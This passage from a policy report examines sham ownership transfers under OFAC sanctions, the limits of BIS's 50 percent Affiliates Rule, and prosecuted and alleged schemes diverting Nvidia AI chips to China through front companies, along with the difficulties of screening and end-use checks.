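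The evidence against GVA was unusually direct. According to OFAC (2025), GVA's senior managers twice visited Kerimov's estate in France in 2016 to win the investment, once travelling on his private aircraft. They then dealt with his nephew, Nariman Gadzhiev, who passed on instructions from "the Investor". GVA kept consulting Gadzhiev after the sanctions, including about two attempted sales. In a 2023 court filing, GVA said that Kerimov had "installed" Gadzhiev to manage the investment.

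In June 2025 OFAC fined GVA $215,988,868, the most the law allowed. About $2 million of that was for failing to answer a subpoena properly. GVA had handed over 173 documents and certified that there were no more, but it produced roughly 1,300 others after OFAC moved to penalise it in September 2023. In December 2025 OFAC settled with IPI Partners, a Chicago private equity firm whose leaders knew that a sanctioned oligarch's money was behind an investment. That month it also settled with an individual who had served as fiduciary of a sanctioned person's family trust.

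### OFAC's guidance on sham transfers

OFAC issued general advice based on these cases on 31 March 2026. Its *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) describes a sham as a transfer in which blocked persons give up property on paper but keep the same real interest in it. The property remains blocked, whatever the share register shows.

OFAC tells companies to look for a price that makes no commercial sense, a buyer who is a relative or close associate, a sale with no clear business reason, needless layers of companies, and an old owner who is still involved. Evasive answers and a transfer just before or after a designation are also warning signs. None of these signs is conclusive, even in combination. A sale between strangers at a market price, with competing bidders, suggests that the transfer is genuine. The guidance has no legal force of its own, and OFAC says it does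 not want to disturb honest dealings in property that a blocked person has really given up.

Davis Polk objects that OFAC's current approach to sham transfers undermines the 50 percent rule. In the firm's reading, OFAC used to count a transfer as a sham only if the seller secretly kept an ownership stake. Now any remaining ability of the seller to direct the assets or benefit from them may be enough, which is close to a control test. The warning signs also have innocent explanations, since rich people often put money in trust for their children and a genuine seller has good reason to sell soon after a designation. OFAC gives no example of a company dispelling such suspicion.

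That criticism is largely right, and it matters for anyone who in good faith buys a stake from a sanctioned owner. Davis Polk is less convincing when it adds that the firms OFAC penalised had relied on legal advice based on the 50 percent rule. GVA's lawyers told the firm to keep Kerimov out of any sale, but it consulted Kerimov's nephew anyway.

### How common restructuring is

These cases cannot show how often sanctioned owners restructure. Companies announce sales that free them from sanctions, and OFAC publicises transfers that it blocks, but a quiet transfer that nobody challenges is likely to go unrecorded. Sanctioned owners kept 48.83 percent of Sulzer, 44.95 percent of En+, 44.85 percent of NIS and 19.9 percent of Oerlikon. Three of these four stakes are just below the 50 percent threshold, but they may not be typical, because they come from cases that made the news.

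Measuring the effect would require ownership records for many companies with sanctioned owners, from before and after each owner was sanctioned. A researcher could then check whether stakes between 45 and 50 percent became more common at these companies than at similar companies without sanctioned owners. An increase would still not show whether the sales were real or sham.

### What carries over to BIS

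OFAC makes restructuring expensive because it can freeze the shares, the dividends and the proceeds of a sale when they fall under US jurisdiction. That is why Sulzer held back Renova's money and Deripaska received no money. BIS controls only goods, software and technology, so a listed Chinese company could sell 51 percent of a subsidiary at full price, keep the cash and go on collecting dividends from the other 49 percent. It would lose even less by selling to a friendly buyer.

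Banks risk penalties under OFAC's rule if they handle a blocked person's money, so a restructured company may have to satisfy its banks as well as meet the 50 percent test. Under the Affiliates Rule, it mainly has to satisfy its suppliers.

BIS would also find a sham harder to prove. It took OFAC four years even though Heritage Trust was in Delaware, the shares were in an American company, and the manager with the incriminating records was in San Francisco. When a Chinese company uses a Chinese nominee, the equivalent records can all stay in China. BIS can demand the American supplier's export records, but these would show where the goods went, not who receives the nominee's dividends.

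On the other hand, fewer companies have a strong reason to restructure under the Affiliates Rule than under OFAC's sanctions. Those sanctions can cut a company off from the dollar system and every American supplier. The Affiliates Rule cuts it off only from goods under US jurisdiction, which many covered companies may hardly need. The companies that would gain most from a sale are those that depend on American equipment or software, which are also the ones BIS most wants to reach.

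The listed companies also have more time than Sulzer, which had to find a solution over a weekend. Chinese groups have known the exact BIS threshold since September 2025, and the suspension has given them more than a year to arrange their shareholdings before the rule returns.

BIS has one partial equivalent to the En+ negotiation, in that a covered company can ask the End-User Review Committee for an exemption. The committee could require independent directors or regular reports before agreeing. But a company has little reason to accept such terms if it can sell another 2 percent instead. En+ had to accept them because OFAC had sanctioned it by name.

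## How AI chips are diverted through intermediaries

A Chinese company that wants advanced AI chips gains little by selling 2 percent of a subsidiary, because the chip control applies whatever stake a listed owner holds. It needs someone else to order the chips, preferably in a country that can receive them without a licence, and then forward them. American prosecutors have described a series of these arrangements since 2025. Most of the details come from indictments and criminal complaints, so they are allegations unless a defendant has pleaded guilty.

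### From Nvidia to the final user

Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips in nearly all these cases. Some customers buy from Nvidia itself, some from companies that build the chips into servers, such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo, and others through distributors and resellers, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). Nvidia's orders and invoices show who bought from Nvidia, but they show the final user only if that buyer knows the name and passes it on truthfully.

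A server maker can often trace the chips further. It has a purchase order, an invoice and perhaps the buyer's signed statement of who will use the machines and where, and its compliance staff can ask to inspect the machines. But until someone visits, the staff are relying on the buyer's word.

Distributors add another layer. A few large ones, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, sell mostly to resellers, which are numerous, often small and spread around the world. Each resale produces its own invoice, which the original manufacturer may never see. If the reseller is in the United States, the sale to it isn't an export, so the supplier makes no export filing.

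The first government record of a shipment is usually the electronic filing that the exporter or its freight forwarder, a company that arranges transport, must submit before the goods leave the United States. BIS, the customs service and the Census Bureau can consult these filings, but the public can't. A filing for servers going to Malaysia names the Malaysian recipient that the exporter declared. If someone later flies the servers to China, the second trip needs an American licence but doesn't produce another American export filing.

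The freight forwarder has an air waybill or a bill of lading, which describes the cargo and the parties to the shipment. It may also store or repack the goods, and the export papers may list it as the recipient. American investigators often cannot trace the goods past the forwarder because the next set of papers belongs to a foreign company. Avellar and Grunewald point out that following the goods further may require access to that company's records and help from its government.

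The final user has the delivery records and knows which machines are running. BIS's general record-keeping rules do not require a buyer to keep an inventory log, although certain approved data centres must keep one. An official can therefore add up everything a company has bought over two years but cannot tell from those records what is still in its warehouse.

Money moves in the opposite direction to the chips and has sometimes revealed a buyer that the shipping papers concealed. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) observe in *5G CATS* that investigators typically rebuild the route months or years later from shipping and payment records.

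### American companies that bought for China

In several cases the first intermediary was a small company in the United States. Its suppliers made what looked like a domestic sale, and the company exported the chips itself.

In August 2025 prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two Chinese nationals living in California, Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, with exporting Nvidia chips to China without licences between October 2022 and July 2025. Their company, ALX Solutions, was founded shortly after BIS began requiring licences for the chips. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, ALX sent a December 2024 shipment and at least 20 earlier ones to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Those companies do not appear to have paid ALX, which instead received money from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024. A supplier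 that sold chips to ALX would not have seen the onward shipment or these payments.

Four other defendants, Ho, Raymond, Li and Chen, allegedly sent chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand between September 2023 and November 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that they used a Florida company, Janford Realtor, which did no real estate business despite its name. Prosecutors say 400 A100 chips, an older Nvidia model, reached China this way before investigators disrupted two further exports of newer chips.

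The evidence in Operation Gatekeeper, which prosecutors in Houston announced in December 2025, is firmer because one defendant, Alan Hao Hsu, had already pleaded guilty. Hsu and Hsu's company, Hao Global, entered guilty pleas to smuggling and unlawful export activities on 10 October 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice says in *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* that Hsu and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Hao Global received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China.

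The $160 million figure overstates the value of the chips that reached China. Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* reports that prosecutors estimated this value at about $50 million and that Hsu and Hao Global paid $53 million. The shipments went through Singapore and Malaysia with false papers. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, with sentencing set for February 2026.

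The Wire China used court documents to trace one order. On 15 January 2025 a company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 Nvidia boards, which held 800 H100 and 1,600 H200 chips. The parties then agreed to split the order into three transactions, starting with 32 boards.

Lenovo could see Hao Global's order and payment, but could not tell from the payment that Fortune Global had supplied the money. One of Fortune Global's suppliers described Fortune Global in regulatory filings as a subsidiary of another company, Shengda. Shengda did not respond to The Wire China's questions, and both companies' English-language websites went offline after the publication made contact. An ownership test would cover Fortune Global if a restricted party owned at least half of it, but a check on Hao Global's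 owners would still not have shown who was paying.

The Justice Department charged two more men in the same operation, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, both in custody when it announced the case. According to the complaint against Gong, a New York technology company owner, conspirators obtained chips through straw purchasers, who claimed the chips were for American customers or for countries to which exports needed no licence. Workers in American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company, "SANDKYAN", and the shipping papers described the chips as generic computer parts.

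Yuan ran a Virginia company, the American subsidiary of a large Beijing IT firm. Prosecutors allege that Yuan recruited inspectors to check the mislabelled chips for a Hong Kong logistics company, agreed to tell them not to mention China, and later discussed a false story to get detained goods released.

The largest case with an American company as the alleged front involves EarthMade Computer, a server business near Los Angeles. Police arrested its owner, Greg Lui, on 1 October 2026. In *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice accuses Lui of smuggling more than $300 million in servers to China, using false paperwork and shipping through other countries. An FBI official went further and said Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government.

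According to the indictment described in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026), EarthMade bought restricted servers in 2023 and 2024 and sent them to Malaysia and Singapore with documents identifying permitted users and destinations. The servers then allegedly went on to China. Between January and October 2024, EarthMade allegedly received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia. A shipping company normally earns a fee for moving someone else's servers, so payments of that size suggest that the two companies were paying on behalf of a hidden customer. EarthMade's suppliers would not have seen these payments. Lui is charged with conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money.

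### False buyers in Southeast Asia

In other alleged schemes, the buyer listed on the order was a company in Southeast Asia. In March 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice charged three people, Zheng, Kelly and English, with conspiring from about May 2023 to obtain servers from a California hardware company and ship them to China through Thailand. They allegedly listed Thai companies as the purchasers. According to prosecutors, English approached the supplier in October 2023, claiming to act for one of those companies.

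Nvidia told CRN, in *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, that the would-be smugglers had failed its checks and received no chips from Nvidia. If so, the seller's checks worked in this case. The case is weaker evidence of how often such checks work, because a buyer that passes them is less likely to appear in an indictment.

The biggest case, also from March 2026, shows how insiders can help a scheme get past those checks. Prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and director of Super Micro, a large American server manufacturer; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. Court papers don't name the company.

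The U.S. Department of Justice describes the alleged route in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Brokers with customers in China worked with Liaw and Chang, who told executives of an unnamed Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for its own use. The manufacturer assembled many of the servers in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to the Southeast Asian company. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

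The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. To get the orders approved, the defendants and company executives allegedly gave the manufacturer's compliance staff false records showing the company as the end user.

When those staff came to audit a warehouse in August 2025, the thousands of servers they found were non-working replicas. The real ones had already gone to China. Sun and another broker later prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. Surveillance cameras recorded the two brokers doing this.

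Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Chang is a fugitive. Super Micro faces no charges and blames "three rogue individuals" for getting around its controls.

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a fourth defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a fugitive Chinese businessman. They allege that Shao paid for servers, arranged their shipment to China and used several companies as fronts. The hidden customers allegedly included Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud-computing company that American officials had been investigating for two years.

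### Megaspeed

Megaspeed began as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a video-game company in Shenzhen. It was incorporated in 2015 as 7Road International and changed its name in March 2023, when Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, took ownership, according to iNews24, a South Korean news site citing the Associated Press.

Megaspeed's ownership changed again within the year. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), a Reuters report based on company filings, names Swiftdata, a Singapore company incorporated in October 2023, as the sole owner. Tan Yong Peng, a Singaporean, became a director of Swiftdata on 31 October and of Megaspeed less than two weeks later. Alice Huang ceased to be managing director at about the same time, after eight months in the role.

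BIS announced that October that its chip control would also cover overseas companies with a Chinese parent. Under the new test, a seller would have needed a licence to supply the company with advanced chips while 7Road owned it. But 7Road had given up ownership seven months before the announcement, so a seller who checked only the current register in 2024 would have found a Singaporean company with a Singaporean owner. The dates don't establish why Swiftdata was formed.

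The filings did not fully describe who ran the business. American and Singaporean officials interviewed Alice Huang as chief executive in June 2025, more than a year and a half after she reportedly stopped being managing director. Singapore's government later described her as a former chief executive, chairwoman and key controller. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that the police found too little evidence to charge her over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but warned her for knowingly understating her role. This suggests that checking names on the register would have missed an important person, though it does not prove that Swiftdata was a nominee owner.

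Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue rose from nothing to $294 million. Yet its cash-flow statement for 2024 records only $844,555 spent on investing activities. Customers' deposits or credit from suppliers might explain the difference, and internal records that Reuters later reviewed show very large deposits.

Those records list about $13.3 billion of AI computing deals in 2024 and 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). Apex Enterprise Solutions, the Singapore unit of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, often appears in them, with agreements for Nvidia Blackwell systems and for computing capacity until 2028. The unit's deposits came to $3.6 billion, according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (2026). The records also include an $804 million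 order for Nvidia GB300 systems from a supplier linked to Inspur, the listed Chinese conglomerate.

The $13.3 billion total combines contracts, loans, deposits and linked transactions, including about $300 million of agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries. The same hardware may therefore be counted more than once, and the total does not measure the value of chips bought or smuggled. The Alibaba deals may also have involved servers that stayed in Southeast Asia, because renting computing time on someone else's chips came under separate rules on remote access.

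Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. The *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) describes what followed. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean officials also inspected Megaspeed's premises. The Justice Department then took over the lead in a criminal investigation.

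Singapore has barred Alice Huang from returning and is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. Some American officials suspect that Huang had ties to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. That suspicion has no bearing on whether Megaspeed diverted chips.

Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing throughout. *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (China Money Network, 2026) quotes a December 2025 statement in which the company said that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had confirmed there was no evidence of illicit transfers. Neither the American departments' account nor the continuing criminal investigation supports the idea that BIS had cleared the company. In November 2026 Megaspeed said that its business was lawful, that Alice Huang had left on 30 August 2025 and that it had hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation.

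The December 2026 indictment is the first formal U.S. accusation linking Megaspeed to diversion. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that Shao's companies placed orders that were really for Megaspeed and customers in China, some with ties to the Chinese military. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, and no court has tested the allegation.

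Super Micro says it stopped doing business with Megaspeed in February 2025. If Shao's companies ordered servers for Megaspeed after that date, they would have helped Megaspeed get around Super Micro's ban, just as a front company helps a buyer get around the Entity List.

### TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

A front company can also order chips from a factory instead of buying finished ones. Huawei designs its own AI processors, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's leading contract chipmaker, stopped supplying it in September 2020. By then US rules covered chips made abroad with American technology if Huawei was a party to the transaction.

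In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to study them, found a TSMC-made chip inside Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. TSMC notified the American government. Reuters reported that TSMC had also suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer connected with the bitcoin-mining equipment maker Bitmain, after finding that a chip it had made for Sophgo matched the one in Huawei's processor. Sophgo said it had obeyed the law and had never had a business relationship with Huawei.

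Unlike a server seller, TSMC receives its customers' design files, so its engineers could see that Sophgo had ordered a large AI chip and could ask why a company of its kind needed so many. But the files did not have to name the final user, and finished chips go to other companies for packaging and assembly. The match between Sophgo's chip and the one in the Huawei product became public only after someone opened the product.

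In March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend 910B chips for Huawei through intermediaries. The following month Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million chips matching the Sophgo design. These are unpackaged pieces of silicon that Huawei still had to combine with memory, and each is less powerful than Nvidia's best chips.

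BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025, about three months after the discovery. In April Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

### Whether a 50 percent test would have covered the buyers

Most of these sales took place before the Affiliates Rule existed. Even if the rule had been in force throughout, it would have covered hardly any of the buyers, based on what has been reported about their ownership.

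| Case | Buyer on the order | What is known about ownership | Would a 50 percent test have covered it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, 2025 | ALX Solutions | American company; no reported listed owner | No |
| Florida, 2025 | Janford Realtor | American company; no reported listed owner | No |
| Operation Gatekeeper | Hao Global | American company owned by Hsu | No |
| EarthMade, 2026 | EarthMade Computer | American company owned by Lui | No |
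| Thailand, 2026 | Thai companies, allegedly as cover | No reported listed owner | Probably not |
| Super Micro, March 2026 | Unnamed Southeast Asian company | Prosecutors describe no listed owner | Probably not |
| Super Micro, December 2026 | Shao's companies | Prosecutors call them Shao's own | Only if Shao or another restricted party owned at least half |
| Megaspeed | Megaspeed | Owned by Swiftdata; no reported listed owner | Probably not |
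| TSMC and Huawei | Sophgo | Linked to Bitmain; no sign that Huawei owned half | Probably not |

The 50 percent rule would not have covered four of the nine buyers because they were American. For the same reason, it would not have covered Yuan's Virginia employer even if BIS listed its parent in Beijing. The obstacle to applying the rule to the foreign buyers is that nobody has reported a listed owner for them. A concealed stake could bring some of them under the rule, but BIS would have to find it first.

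These cases are not a representative sample of would-be chip buyers. The broader chip control already restricted sales to buyers with a visible Chinese parent, so smugglers had good reason to avoid such buyers. That may be partly why an ownership test looks useless here. Either way, reviving the test would add little against this kind of front company.

Asking about ownership might still have helped indirectly. A supplier that requested Janford's company records would have had reason to ask why a property firm wanted AI chips, and one that looked into Megaspeed's history would have found a link to Shenzhen.

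### How many chips have been smuggled

Nobody has a reliable count of the AI chips smuggled into China, because smugglers hide their shipments. In June 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence was thin. The following month the Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people in the trade to estimate that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. That period followed a tightening of American controls, so multiplying the figure by four would not give a sound annual estimate.

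The prosecutions of 2025 and 2026 offer a different approach, which is to add up only what prosecutors say actually reached China. The figures are $510 million in the Super Micro case, $300 million for EarthMade and $50 million for Hao Global:

*510 + 300 + 50 = $860 million*

If the allegations are true, this figure is low, because it leaves out the smaller cases and counts only a few weeks of the Super Micro scheme. Counting the full $2.5 billion that the Southeast Asian company spent would bring the total to $2.85 billion, but prosecutors have not said publicly that all of those servers went to China.

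An order in the EarthMade indictment provides a rough way to convert dollar values into chip counts. Lui allegedly bought 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or roughly $281,000 each. If each server held eight chips, a common arrangement, each chip cost about $35,000, including its share of the server. At that price, $860 million would buy around 24,000 chips and $2.85 billion around 81,000. Both estimates would be lower for newer, more expensive chips and higher for cheaper models.

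Even on the generous assumption about Super Micro, the prosecutions account for well under 140,000 chips, which is Grunewald and Fist's median for 2024 alone, though the cases span several years. Either investigators have found only part of the trade or the median was too high, and the court cases can't show which. The bottom of the 2025 range, 10,000 chips, looks rather low, because one alleged scheme may have moved more than that in a few weeks of 2025.

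In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments said that 17 defendants in six investigations faced charges over billions of dollars' worth of smuggled semiconductors. These are probably the six American cases described above, which had 17 defendants at that point, counting Hao Global as one. Shao's indictment has since added another.

Nvidia has generally played down the scale of the trade. Its co-founder Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. After the first Super Micro and Thailand indictments, the company maintained that its checks were working. In November 2026 it said investigators had "thoroughly investigated and debunked" the claims about Megaspeed a year earlier.

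Huang's sworn testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in early December was more qualified. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Huang said diversion was hard to control because it probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer". That fits the Super Micro allegations fairly well, since Super Micro was Nvidia's customer, the Southeast Asian company was Super Micro's, and the users in China came after that. It is less persuasive as a reason why nobody could have noticed, because a Super Micro director was allegedly arranging the sales.

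Huang also told Congress that he had seen no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed. He has admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him, so his assurances about that company deserve less weight than an independent inspection. Prosecutors have not accused him or Nvidia of taking part in the alleged scheme. Nvidia says it is cooperating with the government, and it has delayed its quarterly report while it examines possible export-control violations.

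## Why fronts are hard to detect and prosecute

Investigators usually start looking for the hidden customer behind a chip order by checking the buyer's entry in a company register. The entry may be accurate but unhelpful, as with Hao Global, whose registered owner was buying for someone else. If a front has a hidden owner, exporters can't see most of the records that might name that person, and American officials usually have to ask a foreign government for them.

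### What company registers show

Hong Kong, Singapore, Malaysia, the British Virgin Islands and mainland China require most companies to identify their beneficial owners, but none publishes the names without restrictions.

| Place | What anyone can look up | What companies must record for the authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | Directors and registered shareholders | Anyone with more than 25% or significant control, in a register the company keeps itself |
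| Singapore | Directors and registered shareholders and, since 2025, whether they are nominees | Anyone with more than 25% or significant control, and the people nominees act for |
| Malaysia | Directors and registered shareholders | Beneficial owners, starting at 20% |
| British Virgin Islands | The company's local agent and, for a fee, its current directors | Beneficial owners, starting at 10% |
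| Mainland China | Directors and, for limited liability companies, registered shareholders | Beneficial owners, starting at 25%, and anyone else with actual control |

Hong Kong's arrangement makes investigation harder because the police have to ask the company or its service provider for the register, and either could warn the owner. Singapore's 2025 change is the most useful to an exporter because the public entry now shows whether a shareholder is a nominee. That is a good reason to ask who the real owner is, although the entry doesn't include the owner's name.

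All these rules rely on the company telling the truth. A nominee who has agreed to hide the real owner can file their own name as the beneficial owner, and the registrar may have no reason to doubt it. The registers also mostly record individuals, because governments designed them to fight money laundering. A Malaysian company's filing might name a Chinese businessman without mentioning the listed company he holds the shares through.

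China has made its public records harder to use from abroad. In 2023 Wind, a financial-data company in Shanghai, stopped giving some foreign clients access to company registration data. In March 2023 police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained five Chinese employees. Specialists such as Kharon and WireScreen still publish detailed findings from Chinese filings, so foreigners can get much of the data, but an ordinary exporter now has more reason to buy it from a specialist than to send someone to look for it.

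The United States has narrowed its own reporting too. Under the Corporate Transparency Act, most small companies had to start reporting their beneficial owners to the Treasury's financial-crime unit in 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, so the requirement now covers only foreign companies registered to do business there. The public never had access to these reports, but law enforcement did. Losing them matters if an American front has a hidden owner, but it would have made little difference to the cases against Hao Global and EarthMade, because prosecutors charged the companies' known owners.

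### Screening thousands of customers

The exporter has to check its customer before any official does, and a newly formed front will pass a search of the government's lists. Paul, Weiss' *New Commerce Rule Applies Entity List and Other Restrictions* (2025), a law firm's memo on the Affiliates Rule, suggested that clients also check who owns resellers, distributors, financiers and end users. While the rule is suspended, most of that work is voluntary.

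Thea Kendler, the former BIS licensing official, objected to this division of labour before the rule appeared, telling The Wire China that the government was leaving industry to work out what officials would otherwise decide by granting or refusing licences. The think-tank researcher Emily Kilcrease called the rule "a huge shift in terms of compliance" in an interview with Berman and Chen.

An invented example shows why even good screening creates so much work. Suppose an exporter has 10,000 customers, of which 20 are fronts. Its screening flags 80 percent of the fronts and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest customers:

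*true hits = 0.80 × 20 = 16*

*false alarms = 0.05 × 9,980 = 499*

The exporter now has 515 customers to look into, and only about 3 percent of them are fronts. Another four fronts have passed unnoticed. At four hours each, the inquiries would take 2,060 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person. Refusing all 515 would save that time, but the exporter would turn away 31 honest customers for every front it stopped, which is the chilling effect that Kilcrease expected.

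A second check of the flagged customers would help a great deal if it were as accurate as the first and independent of it. It would leave about 13 fronts and 25 honest customers flagged, so about one flagged customer in three would be a front, but it would also wrongly clear three more fronts. A second check is hardly independent if it relies on the same register or on documents from the same customer.

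Concentrating on risky sales works better. If 15 of the 20 fronts are among 500 customers ordering AI servers for delivery to Southeast Asia, screening only those 500 produces 12 true hits and 24 false alarms. The exporter misses the five fronts elsewhere, but its staff can investigate 36 customers properly.

The assumed 80 percent is generous for a check that looks only at ownership, because most of the alleged chip fronts had no reported listed owner. Avellar and Grunewald propose a broader check that also covers a customer's executives, its data-centre addresses and its intended use of the chips. They rate it moderately effective because a capable smuggler could still get past it, and they warn that automated screening services are only as good as their data. Even the broader check might not have caught a server dealer such as EarthMade, which had an obvious reason to buy servers.

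### Inspecting buyers abroad

American officials can also carry out end-use checks, in which they visit a foreign company to see whether the goods are there and whether the company is using them as it said it would. According to the Commerce Department's *China Country Commercial Guide*, BIS can check a shipment even if it needed no licence. This matters because fronts are often used to avoid needing a licence.

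The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. It had completed just over 1,400 the year before, according to the text of an amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026). All but 54 of the 2025 checks took place after the goods had shipped. Export control officers, whom BIS stations at embassies and consulates, carried out 88 percent of them. BIS had only 11 or 12 of these officers in 2025, so they averaged about 140 visits each, or nearly three a week, often in several countries.

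The number of officers is growing. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that the enforcement unit has $122 million and 299 positions for fiscal 2026, with 25 officials stationed overseas (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). The 25 may include unfilled posts, because Kamlager-Dove, a Democratic congresswoman who works on export controls, was still citing 11 officers at a hearing in February. For fiscal 2027 Kessler asked for $301 million, 669 positions and 65 officials overseas, and said that enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle.

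Two audits from 2026 show that more staff would not fix everything. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined checks on goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong. BIS had opened 642 of these checks in five years, or one for every 14,600 of the 9.35 million exports. That ratio exaggerates the gap because, as BIS said of a similar comparison in the other audit, most American exports are outside its jurisdiction and many, such as farm goods, pose no security risk.

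The auditors' other findings are harder to excuse because they concern shipments that BIS had chosen to check. BIS had left 99 of the 642 checks open, and in 23 of those nobody had made the visit. BIS managers learned this from the auditors. The goods in those 23 checks were worth $1.75 million, about the price of six of the AI servers in the EarthMade indictment.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement of Russia* (2026) describes how BIS chose its targets in fiscal 2022 and 2023. Specialists searched millions of shipping records by hand and tracked them in spreadsheets. One specialist looked at the past 12 months of transactions, while another went back five years. A senior official compared the work to "finding a needle in a haystack". In one case, an officer tried to check goods reportedly received by a company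 in Hong Kong, but the company did not respond and had no premises there. The officer recommended putting the company on the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it.

BIS replied that its checks do find problems, since almost 20 percent of the 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus had bad results. Most of those 132 were visits that officials could not complete, and only 38 checks, or about 6 percent of the total, found signs of a violation. That is still a reasonable number for so few officers, but it is a poor measure of how common diversion is, because BIS picks shipments that already look suspicious.

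An end-use check also needs the host government's cooperation. Before October 2022, China had not allowed one for more than two years, a BIS official said in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). Under the policy BIS then adopted, it puts a company on the Unverified List if the host government blocks a check for 60 days, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*. After another 60 days without cooperation, BIS can begin moving the company to the Entity List.

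Pan reported in the South China Morning Post that Chinese companies facing the deadline began contacting American officials to arrange visits. BIS completed more than 130 checks in China over the following year. Consistent with this, the auditors counted 62 checks in China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2022 and 238 in fiscal 2023. The threat worked because these companies had a business to lose, but a shell company that has already forwarded its servers can ignore the deadline and close.

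Even inspectors who gain access can be deceived. Besides the dummy servers in the Super Micro case, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection, according to Avellar and Grunewald. They recommend checking the credentials of everyone present and making sure the machines run.

### Tips, bank reports and shipping data

Some of the best leads have come from people who knew about a scheme. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading the suppliers of AI servers about where the machines would end up. The law minister, K. Shanmugam, said an anonymous tip had prompted the investigation and the servers, from Dell and Super Micro, had gone on to Malaysia. An informant can supply names and messages that registers don't contain, and Congress is considering bills that would pay people for such information.

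The Singapore case also shows how a foreign government can act without enforcing American law. Singapore says it has no duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but lying to a supplier is an offence under its criminal code. Malaysia went further in July 2025 by requiring a permit to export or tranship advanced American AI chips. A smuggler who moves servers through Malaysia without a permit now also breaks Malaysian law, which gives local customs officers their own reason to stop the shipment.

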